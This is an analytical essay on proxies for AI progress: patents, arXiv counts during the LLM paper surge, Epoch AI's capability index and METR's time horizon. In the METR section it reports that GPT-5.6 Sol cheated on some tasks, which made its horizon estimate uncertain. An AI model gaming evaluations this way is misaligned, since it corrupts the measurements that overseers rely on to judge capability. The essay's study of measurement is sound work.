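The four definitions together cover 735,565 patents, but only 1.36% of these, or about 10,000, meet all four. The choice of definition also changes whether AI invention appears to be speeding up or slowing down, which is what people want a proxy to show. This makes the discrepancy more serious than the one between the two counts of GitHub projects, which differed in level but grew alike.

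All four definitions show patenting slowing between 1990 and the early 2000s and picking up after 2010. A long-run trend that appears under every definition is fairly safe to rely on, but a recent change that appears under only two may come from the definitions rather than from patenting itself.

Hötte and colleagues don't say which method is best, because nobody has a clear definition of AI to judge them by. The keyword method shows the strongest growth since 2010, but they point out that people chose its keywords, many of which relate to deep learning, the approach behind most recent systems. The method may therefore exaggerate growth while deep learning is popular, and miss inventions if the field moves on to another approach. They recommend using several definitions at once.

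### What patents reveal about the speed of improvement

Patents contain information about technological progress, but counting them captures very little of it. Benson and Magee studied 28 technologies for which researchers had measured performance over time, for example as watts per dollar for solar panels. Performance grew exponentially in each, at rates from about 3% a year for electric motors to 65% for sending information by optical fibre.

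For each technology, they collected the patents that belonged to both the most relevant US class and the most relevant international class. They then tested whether ten features of these patents could predict how fast the technology improved. The table shows the correlations for seven of the ten features.

| Feature of a technology's patents | Correlation with rate of improvement |
|---|---|
| Citations received within three years | 0.76 |
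| Average date of the patents they cite | 0.72 |
| Average age of the patents they cite | −0.59 |
| Average year of publication | 0.54 |
| All citations received, per patent | 0.48 |
| Number of patents | 0.33 |
| Share of references to scientific literature | 0.20 |

The number of patents in a technology had no statistically significant correlation with its rate of improvement. For example, combustion engines had 19,094 patents and improved by 5.7% a year, while magnetic resonance imaging had 1,778 and improved by 47.5% a year. Fast-improving technologies had patents that relied on recent inventions and that other inventors cited soon after publication.

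The figure of 0.76 is a correlation, though some people have misquoted it as an R², including Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017) in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*. Early citations alone had an R² of 0.53. Adding the average year of publication raised it to 0.64, the best result of any model Benson and Magee report. *Correction* (Benson and Magee, 2016) changed some coefficients in the regression table but not the R² values. Benson and Magee also estimated that even a perfect theory would reach only 0.80 to 0.84, because rates of improvement are hard to measure.

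The result held up well when the data changed. When the 28 technologies were split randomly into two halves ten times, the correlation for early citations had a standard deviation of only 0.07 across the halves, compared with 0.20 for the number of patents. The two best features also worked about as well with only patents from up to 12 years earlier.

The number of patents may matter so little because a technology depends mostly on work done elsewhere. Benson and Magee found that about 90% of the patents cited by a technology's patents come from outside that technology. In their view, a growing stock of inventions from all fields is available to every technology, but a technology's own characteristics determine how well it can use them. They also accept another explanation, that the number of patents is a poor measure of effort.

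The study has two limits for tracking AI in real time. The best feature takes three years to observe, because other inventors need time to cite a patent. The second-best avoids this delay because a patent's references are available the day it comes out. More importantly, Benson and Magee explain why some technologies improve faster than others but assume that each technology's rate is constant, so their results don't show whether citations would reveal a change of pace within one technology.

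### From 28 technologies to 1,757

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended the idea to 1,757 technologies that cover 97% of US patents from 1976 to 2015. They used a feature called centrality, which measures how often a patent lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. In 30 technologies with measured performance, average centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate. Leaving out a small statistical correction, their formula is

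estimated improvement rate = e^(6.22 × centrality − 4.97)

Centrality ranges from 0 to 1, so an increase of 0.1 multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.9.

This approach could be useful for software, where researchers have rarely measured performance over long periods. The twenty fastest technologies on the list are all related to software, led by network management at an estimated 229% a year. But the fastest of the 28 technologies that Benson and Magee studied improved by only 65% a year. The formula's highest estimates are therefore far above the rates on which anyone has tested this kind of estimate, and they are for software, where estimates are hardest to check.

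Singh and colleagues also found that the number of patents accounts for only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates across the 1,757 technologies. This is weaker confirmation of the earlier result than it seems, because they used estimated rates rather than measured ones. They had also adjusted centrality for the number of patents in each patent's main class, which could hide some of the effect of size. The 28 technologies with measured rates are better evidence, despite the much smaller sample.

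Barry and colleagues tested patent-based prediction on hybrid corn, a technology outside the original 28. They found from field trials and patent documents that yields had improved by between 1.2% and 2.4% a year. Using patents that companies had filed before 2008, they predicted 1.5%. Predictions from later patents no longer matched because companies had changed their patenting practices. Any sudden shift in what AI companies choose to patent could make the proxy fail in the same way, even if the rate of AI progress stayed the same.

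### Does knowledge grow more slowly than papers?

Some researchers argue that document counts overstate progress because each new document adds less than the last. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million patents from 1976 to 2020. The number of publications grew exponentially, but the paper's measure of knowledge grew almost linearly.

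Their measure, the knowledge quantification index, treats knowledge as order in a network of citations. Imagine picking a citation at random and asking how much information it takes to identify the paper at one end of it. The answer, in bits, is the network's Shannon entropy. It takes less information if one already knows which papers built on which, and the amount still needed is the structural entropy. The index is the difference:

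knowledge = Shannon entropy − structural entropy

Kang and colleagues fitted straight lines and exponential curves to the first 70% of each series and used them to forecast the rest. The straight lines were more accurate for both publications and patents. The same was true in 19 disciplines, including computer science, and in 292 narrower subjects. The lines had bends, where growth changed from one steady rate to another. These bends tended to occur when a field produced highly disruptive papers, meaning papers that later researchers cite without also citing the work before them. The number of publications showed no noticeable change at the bends.

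If this is right, paper counts both exaggerate long-run growth and miss the breakthroughs. But the main result is much less surprising given how the index is calculated. The Shannon entropy of a network with N papers can't exceed log₂ N, and subtracting the structural entropy can only lower it. The index therefore has a ceiling of about 10 bits for a thousand papers, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. When the number of papers grows exponentially, this ceiling rises linearly, so linear growth is the fastest the index can sustain. Rescher's argument for a logarithmic law had the same weakness.

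The straight lines give some information, because the index could have grown more slowly than its ceiling. But they can't count as evidence against exponential growth of knowledge in some other sense. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their index is new and not yet widely accepted, and that it doesn't take the papers' content into account.

Their second test doesn't use the index. For 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960, the time from conjecture to proof showed no significant change. This is weak support for linear growth, because if twice as many mathematicians work on twice as many conjectures, total output doubles even though each proof takes as long as before.

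By contrast, Singh and colleagues cite consistent evidence that the measured performance of technologies grows exponentially over the long run, even when their patent counts don't. The two findings may be compatible, because bits are a logarithmic unit and exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Counting papers doesn't show which scale is right.

### Large fields and slow turnover

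Chu and Evans argued in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) that a field's growth can slow its progress. According to *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, they analysed 90 million papers and found that new work attracts relatively fewer citations as the volume of research in a field increases. With too many papers to read, researchers keep citing the established ones, which makes it harder for new ideas to challenge them. A rising paper count could therefore mean that new ideas are replacing old ones more slowly.

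AI is a natural place to look for this effect because it is a large field dominated by one approach. Hötte and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that AI research has narrowed towards deep learning and neglected other methods. Yet three of the four measures that Epoch AI tested showed capabilities improving faster after the field had become very large. Both can be true, since developers may make rapid progress by improving and enlarging one kind of system while few new ideas displace the old ones. Chu and Evans measured which ideas researchers pay attention to, which doesn't directly show how well the resulting technology works.

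A related study measured disruption directly, using the same kind of index that Kang and colleagues used to identify breakthroughs. According to *Pandora's Box* (2023), a short commentary on the study, the research covered 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, and found that the great increase in output had brought no significant increase in innovation. Repeating the analysis on four other collections of papers gave similar results.

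Vincent Holst and colleagues challenged the study in 2024, arguing that databases often lack the reference lists of older papers and that the index gives any cited paper without references the highest possible disruption score. As records improved, such papers became rarer, so the average score would have fallen even if science had not changed. The original authors replied that the decline remains when they leave those papers out. Either way, the index depends on how later papers cite a given paper, so it takes years to show whether this year's AI research was disruptive.

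## Do paper counts still work when AI writes papers?

Almost all the evidence on papers as a proxy comes from years when people wrote papers themselves. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have since made writing much easier, and the pattern in paper counts has started to change. The change is easiest to see on arXiv, which publishes its monthly totals quickly.

### The surge on arXiv

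In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, the most in any month since it opened in 1991. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced arXiv's new limits on authors, compares this with 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. The figure for September 2025 comes from a Polish news report, RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* The table gives growth as a continuous rate, which is the change per year in the natural logarithm of the count.

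| September | Submissions | Growth per year since the row above | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | | |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 9% | 7.6 years |
| 2025 | 26,646 | 26% | 2.7 years |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 42% | 1.7 years |

Over the last two years together, growth averaged 34% a year, which is 3.7 times the earlier rate.

September 2026 was unusually busy, though, with submissions up 51% on September 2025. According to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints*, arXiv received 270,685 submissions from January to September, 30% more than in the same months of 2025. Growth of 30% is a continuous rate of 26%, still nearly three times the old pace.

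The AI category, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold in two years, according to the Russian news site The Insider, so it doubled about every nine months. The Insider adds that the other sections doubled, which can't be quite right. The total rose by slightly less than a factor of two, so the rest of arXiv must have grown by less than that. (Gault (2026), a journalist at 404 Media, attributes the sixfold rise to computer science as a whole, but IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) also gives it for cs.AI.)

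### A doubling that came from the wrong date

An apparent surge in papers can come entirely from how they are counted. In February 2026, Peter Woit, who blogs about physics and mathematics, searched arXiv for recent papers in high-energy theory, a branch of theoretical physics. He had been expecting AI agents to flood the field with mediocre papers. In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, Woit (2026) reported that submissions had nearly doubled. A commenter, Jerry Ling, pointed out that Woit had searched by the date of each paper's latest version instead of its first submission. Woit recounted and corrected the post.

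| Period | By latest version | By first submission |
|---|---|---|
| December, 2024 to 2025 | 780 to 1,192 (+53%) | 815 to 855 (+5%) |
| January, 2025 to 2026 | 659 to 1,137 (+73%) | 544 to 617 (+13%) |
| 1–15 February, 2025 to 2026 | 333 to 581 (+74%) | 276 to 311 (+13%) |

Fowlie (2026) reproduced the false surge with a short simulation of an archive that receives about 250 papers a month for five years. Authors post a revised version of each paper about six months later, and a search by latest version counts each paper once, in the month of its last change. In an older month, about 250 revised papers from earlier months replace those that moved to later months, so the count is correct. The newest month also includes about 250 revised papers, but its own 250 are still counted there because they haven't been revised yet. It therefore shows about 500 papers, twice the true number, although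 the archive isn't growing.

The false surge is easy to mistake for news because it always appears in the months just before someone runs the search. Two of Woit's readers posted an AI-generated analysis that found a real surge in revisions and included speculation that authors were using AI to revise their papers. Fowlie calls that explanation unwarranted. The September totals don't have this error because arXiv counted papers by the month it received them.

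### Why the old exponent fails

Anyone who still assumed a power law with a fixed exponent would conclude that AI has progressed 3.7 times as fast since September 2024 as in the eight years before. That is far more than the 90% speed-up Epoch AI found in the best ECI scores.

This conclusion assumes that a paper still represents as much research as it used to. Suppose a researcher works 48 weeks a year and needs eight weeks to produce a result and four to write it up. With an LLM, the writing takes half a week. She can report each result in one paper or split it into three.

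| Time to write a paper | Papers per result | Results per year | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Four weeks | 3 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Half a week | 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Half a week | 3 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

When writing was slow, the researcher would have produced 40% fewer results if she had split them across more papers. With the LLM, splitting reduces her results by only about a tenth. If she starts splitting when she gets the LLM, she writes almost four times as many papers but produces only a quarter more results.

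Something similar seems to be happening on arXiv. Boboris writes that practical limits used to restrict how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and that submissions per author to open archives are now rising sharply. Gault quotes arXiv as reporting more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more articles that authors have split from a single study. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small proportion of authors for many of the low-quality papers.

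Journal submissions are growing too, so researchers moving from journals to arXiv can't be the whole explanation. Dahl (2026) reports in *Is Growth Always Good News* that submissions to journals on ScholarOne, a widely used submission system, were up 33% year over year in early 2026, compared with 17% a year earlier. Dahl runs ScholarOne, so he has good data but also a commercial interest in the subject.

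One can separate the two effects by writing the number of papers as the number of results times the number of papers per result:

growth of papers = growth of results + growth of papers per result

If results had kept growing at 9% a year and papers per result had stayed the same, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. The other 15,600 would then come from a 63% rise in papers per result over two years. But if results had sped up to 20% a year, papers per result would have risen by only 32%. The count is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which is true. In the power law, the constant c drifts down as each paper represents less progress.

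### How many papers use AI?

LLMs overuse certain words, so researchers can estimate how common LLM-assisted writing is from the rising frequency of those words. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1.1 million papers and found a steady increase in LLM use up to September 2024. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) applied a newer version to the full texts of open-access biomedical papers. By the end of 2025, 89% of these papers contained an excess of LLM-associated vocabulary. LLM use was about twice as common in discussion paragraphs (68%) as in methods paragraphs (32%).

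Estimates of how many abstracts involve LLMs depend heavily on the method. According to *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Kobak's team had earlier estimated that at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024 involved LLMs, but the new method gives 31%. The report also quotes Andrew Gray of University College London, who warns that detection tools can't distinguish text written by an LLM from text whose grammar an LLM only polished.

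Far fewer authors say that they used AI. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using LLMs, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of arXiv mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

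Counts of papers that acknowledge AI use are best read as a minimum. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) describes a study of more than 75,000 papers in which only 76 disclosed using AI writing tools, about one in 40 of those the researchers suspected of using them. Journal policies haven't helped much. The Scientist's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use* describes a study of more than a million papers in which journals with and without AI policies had similar shares of suspected AI text.

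Acknowledgements of AI use can also rise because authors have become more open about it. arXiv requires authors to report significant use of generative AI, and in May 2026 it announced one-year suspensions for submitting unchecked LLM output. The mathematics figures come from just before and just after that announcement, so fear of suspension may account for part of the increase.

None of these percentages can correct the paper count. If an author asks an LLM to improve the English in a paper she would have written anyway, the share of papers that use AI rises but the total stays the same, so even a share of 89% could mean no extra papers.

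### Could the surge itself be a sign of progress?

The surge includes meaningless papers as well as real results, but one could argue that it is still good evidence of AI progress because older models could not have caused it. Data & Society, a research institute, describes arXiv moderators struggling with fluent but hollow prose, and quotes one who says meaningless papers are often impossible to spot without careful reading. RMF24, however, reports that the mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss came across a paper with a correct solution to a long-standing problem, although the write-up was makeshift. By Abrishami's count, 6% of the mathematics preprints in August credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

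This argument has some force, but it would make the paper count a measure of LLM use rather than research output. The count would then depend on how many people write papers with LLMs, how much time each of them saves, and how many of their papers get past the moderators. Only part of that depends on how capable the models are. The count could keep rising for years after models learned to write papers, just because more people had heard about it. It could also level off once everyone used them, even if the models were still improving quickly.

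Using the count this way would require a new exponent, and the two years since 2024 are a poor basis for estimating one. The 6% figure is a better sign of what AI can do than the total, because it doesn't rise when people merely write faster. But it depends on authors judging AI's contribution accurately and reporting it honestly.

### Goodhart's law and the new rules

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to a broader claim, that a measure stops being reliable once people have something to gain from raising it. A proxy fails this way when people can easily raise it without producing more of what it stands for.

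People flood arXiv because universities and funders reward long publication lists, not to distort estimates of AI progress. This reward has existed for decades, but the work of writing papers limited how much researchers could exploit it. LLMs have removed much of that work, and the reward remains.

Archives have responded with new rules, and each one changes the paper counts again. The Decoder reports that arXiv stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers unless they had already passed peer review. Gault lists this and later changes, including a rule that new authors need an endorsement from an established author. CERN Courier (2026) describes the year-long suspension, which requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. Cohen (2026), the director of the social science archive SocArXiv, writes that the archive turned away papers about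 AI models and the future of AI for about three months, with exceptions for some empirical work.

| Date | Rule | Likely effect on counts of AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | arXiv accepts computer science reviews and position papers only after peer review | Removes some papers and delays others |
| From November 2025 | SocArXiv pauses submissions on AI topics | A sharp fall for three months, then a rebound |
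| January 2026 | New arXiv authors need an endorsement | Fewer papers from newcomers |
| May 2026 | arXiv suspends authors for unchecked LLM output | Fewer careless papers |
| October 2026 | arXiv accepts two papers a month from each submitter | Fewer papers from the most prolific submitters |

SocArXiv's pause is the clearest example of the problem. Anyone who measured AI research by counting SocArXiv's AI papers would have concluded that the research nearly stopped in the winter of 2025–26.

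The October cap is easier to get around. It counts rejected papers, but a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, as The Insider explains. The astrophysics blog telescoper (2026) predicts that large collaborations will take turns submitting. In October arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, close to the average monthly increase over the previous year. The total might have been even higher without the cap, but one month is too little to tell.

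If the cap starts to work, the count will be even harder to interpret. With each submitter limited to two papers a month, the total would depend more on how many people submit and less on how much research they do. A slowdown in submissions in 2027 might then have nothing to do with the pace of AI progress.

### Research that companies don't publish

Paper counts can also understate progress, because companies keep some results to themselves. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, gave no details of the model's size, training data or training methods, and cited competition and safety as reasons. Such unpublished work may improve what AI systems can do more than thousands of ordinary papers.

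The two distortions don't cancel out. The surge adds many papers that represent little progress, while secrecy removes a few that represent a lot, so both make the count a poorer guide to the frontier. If the leading companies had withheld 100 important papers in September 2026, publishing them would have raised that month's arXiv total by only 0.25%. Secrecy also makes changes hard to interpret. If companies suddenly published work they had held back for years, the literature would seem to leap forward even though the systems hadn't changed.

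### Three repairs

The quickest fix is to count distinct authors instead of papers. Suppose 1,050 people each submit one paper a month, and then 50 of them start submitting ten. The number of papers rises by 43%, to 1,500, but the number of authors stays the same. The author count is available as soon as the papers are, and it removes most of the effect of splitting results across several papers. But it measures how many people do research, which is an input, and is a poor measure of what they find. It also rises when LLMs bring in newcomers. RMF24 reports that people outside academic mathematics now use AI to produce papers that once required a specialist.

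Counting only papers that a journal or conference has accepted filters out work that fails peer review. This adds a moderate delay, which Fowlie assumed to be about six months between posting and publication. But the filter only works if the acceptance standard stays the same. A conference that always accepts 30% of submissions will accept twice as many papers when submissions double, even if none of the extra papers is any good, and one with a fixed number of places will accept the same number every year, however much good work it receives. Conferences are also changing their rules. For 2027, ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has limited each author to 20 submissions, or to one if they have never published at a major AI conference.

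Citations come closest to measuring whether a paper mattered, and in Benson and Magee's study of patents they were a much better guide than counts. But if the number of papers rises by half and each still cites 30 others, total citations also rise by half. An analyst could correct for this by measuring each paper's share of all citations made in the same period, though authors who split their results across several papers could still inflate that share by citing themselves.

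| Repair | Delay | Main distortion it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct authors | Almost none | Authors who submit many papers | Rises with newcomers; measures an input |
| Accepted papers | About six months | Papers that fail peer review | Depends on acceptance rates and limits |
| Citations | About three years | Papers that nobody uses | Rises with the number of citing papers |

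None of the three measures captures research that companies never publish. Counting distinct authors is the best choice for a monthly reading, because the other two measures arrive too late to show a change of pace while it is happening. Accepted papers can serve as a check half a year later. Citations would not show how much the papers of September 2026 mattered until September 2029, using the three-year window from Benson and Magee's study.

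## Are capability indices better proxies?

Benchmark scores avoid many of the problems with paper counts because they measure what models can do rather than what people write. But a single benchmark doesn't stay useful for long, because models tend to saturate it, or come close to the maximum score, within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is a recent example. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scores 32% on the current version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. By late November 2026, the best score was 100%.

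Benchmarks have the same problem at the bottom of their range. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. If models improve steadily, a chart of scores on one benchmark will therefore show almost no progress at first, then rapid progress, then almost none again.

A capability index combines many benchmarks so that it can keep measuring progress on harder ones after easier ones saturate. Douglas and Verstyuk built theirs by chaining percentage improvements, while the ECI estimates how difficult each benchmark is.

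### How the ECI works

The ECI's method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model m has a capability, C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the three:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

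A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both difficulties. On ARC-AGI, the slope times this gap is 0.966, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)), or 72%. On WeirdML, the product is 0.368, so the expected score is 59%.

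The slope also determines how long a benchmark remains useful. A model must gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 to do so on WeirdML. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that takes about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML, which fits Epoch's range of one to three years.

In practice, only the scores are known, and the formula has to run backwards:

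C_m = D_b + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α_b

An invented example shows how this connects models that never took the same test. Two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. One model took both and scored 73% on the easier one, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on the harder one, which puts it 10 points below. The harder benchmark is therefore 20 points more difficult. If an old model took only the easier test and scored 50%, and a new model took only the harder one and scored 73%, the new model is 30 points ahead of the old one.

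Scores near the top or bottom of a benchmark's range are a poor basis for this calculation. Going from 50% to 53% on ARC-AGI adds about half a point to a model's estimated capability, while going from 95% to 98% adds 4.5 points, or about four months of progress at the frontier. A few errors in the answer key could make that much difference.

### Fitting the scale

Ho and colleagues originally fitted this equation to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores. From these they estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, so they had about five scores for each unknown. They adjusted all the unknowns together to minimize the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty for extreme values. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

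Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Their method doesn't use release dates or computing power, and nothing in its equation forces this result.

Those units and their zero point are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The ECI sets these two models at 130 and 150, so one of the original units is worth about 24 ECI points.

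The equation also assumes that a single number can describe a model. This works fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the companies train their models for different strengths. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

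A capability index also depends on the quality of its scores, some of which come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch says it limits this bias by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It can't fully correct for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

### The revision of November 2026

The original method gave one best value for each unknown. In November 2026, Epoch replaced it with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values and their probabilities. An AI model's published ECI is now the average of its range, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

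The new version also treats noise more realistically. Each benchmark has its own noise level, σ_b, and the expected spread of scores around a prediction μ is

standard deviation = 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

If σ_b is 0.10, a model's actual score will typically differ from its expected score by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, but by only 6 when it is 90%.

Epoch AI says it made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. Separate uncertainty intervals are a poor guide to which of two AI models is better, because misjudging the difficulty of a shared benchmark shifts both scores in the same direction. A Bayesian model generates many plausible sets of scores. If one AI model scores higher than the other in 80% of them, it has an 80% probability of being more capable, assuming the Bayesian model's equations are right.

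Past values have changed since the revision. The table compares the values for four models from late 2025 in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 with those on its website in late November.

| Model | ECI in September 2026 | ECI in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 151 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 153 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155 |

The largest change is in Claude Opus 4.5's score, which rose by about two points, or seven weeks of progress at the frontier, though the model itself did not change. Epoch also added new models and scores between the two dates, so the new method may not account for the whole difference.

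The best ECI in late November was 173. Before the revision, Epoch AI had extended its trend line for reasoning models to the same week and got 168.6, with a 90% prediction interval of 165.0 to 174.7. The frontier was therefore almost four months ahead of the trend, but still within the prediction interval.

The growth rate of 14 points a year comes from a single version of the data, so it is safer to use than a new rate calculated from the latest figure. In the same data, the best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. The latest figure would give a frontier growth rate of nearly 18 points a year, since GPT-5 has a value of 150 under both methods and the frontier rose by 23 points from its release in August 2025 to late November 2026. But GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5 grew from 3.3 points to about 5 between the two versions, so the revision may have stretched this part of the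 scale.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty in units that people already understand. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A logistic curve relates each model's chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, β is the slope, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model should succeed at 70% of half-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. This is the same kind of equation as the ECI's, where the logarithm of the horizon corresponds to capability and the logarithm of the task's length to difficulty. The main difference is that METR gets the difficulty from human working times, while Epoch infers it from the models' scores.

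In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is equivalent to about a month of progress at the faster rate.

In May 2026 METR warned that the measure is unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks. Once a model succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and its estimated position depends on the shape of the fitted curve. If β is 0.6 and the longest tasks take 16 hours, a model that succeeds at 60% of them has an estimated horizon of 31 hours. The estimate rises to 66 hours at 70% and 161 hours at 80%. With only ten tasks of that length, one extra success could more than double the estimate.

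METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. Even at the fast rate of progress since 2024, that many doublings would take more than a year.

The ECI puts the same model in a much narrower range, at 161.1 with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4. When Epoch launched the index, it estimated that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so this interval covers only a little more than one doubling. However, the comparison overstates the ECI's advantage, because its interval covers statistical uncertainty but not disagreements about what counts as cheating.

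### A straight line and an exponential

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons for models that had both. They fitted a line to about 60% of these models and checked it on the rest. The result, with the horizon in minutes, was

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The capability index had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same analysis. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both scores. Part of each fit arises because both measures rose over time, which would produce a correlation even if they were unrelated.

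If C rises by a constant 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles every 4.1 months under the formula. Ho and colleagues give about five months in their main text, but about four in the footnote that shows the calculation. The table applies the formula to five of their models.

| Model | Release | Capability | Horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 8 minutes |
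| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 108 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

Both columns describe the same models, but which advance was larger depends on the column. Capability rose more between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (0.47 units) than between o1 and GPT-5 (0.37), while the horizon rose by 38 minutes in the first interval and 135 in the second. Plotted on a linear scale, capability appears to rise steadily and the horizon appears to accelerate sharply.

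The formula also provides a rough check on METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which are 11, 71 and 270 hours. The model scores 11 ECI points above GPT-5, which implies a horizon of about 17 hours by the formula, or about 14 using Epoch's estimate of 5 points per doubling. Both are much closer to METR's lowest figure than to the other two. For a model with an ECI of 173, the formula implies about 107 hours and Epoch's estimate about 73, but nobody can check either until METR has enough longer tasks. All these calculations extrapolate well beyond the models Ho and colleagues used to fit the formula.

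### Neither scale is the true one

Measuring how much AI has improved, rather than just which model is better, requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal improvements. The Celsius scale has equal steps for temperature, but it isn't clear that either the ECI or the time horizon does for AI capability.

The size of a capability difference on the ECI depends on the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. This ratio comes from the curve, and no observation of the models could show that the second improvement is really twice as large. Other S-shaped curves may fit the scores about as well but put the models at different distances from each other. The method also assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption,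 the scores can mostly be used to rank the models, and they provide little information about the gaps between them.

The time horizon has a real zero and real units, but the units are human working time. A slightly harder task may take a person many times as long, so a steady rise in ability could produce exponential growth in the horizon. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If minutes were the natural unit of capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined. Few people would accept this, though their intuition doesn't prove that a logarithmic scale is right.

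This undermines any claim that AI progress follows a power law in some proxy. Suppose that the horizon H does follow one in a proxy X:

H = kX^b

Taking logarithms and using the formula that links the two measures gives

C = a + (b / 3.69) ln X

where a is a constant. The same data now follow a logarithmic law. If the proxy doubles every year and the horizon doubles every four months, the exponent is 3. On the ECI, each doubling of the proxy simply adds about 15 points, and there is no exponent at all. Someone who thinks capability is really the square root of the horizon would get an exponent of 1.5. All three agree about every measurement.

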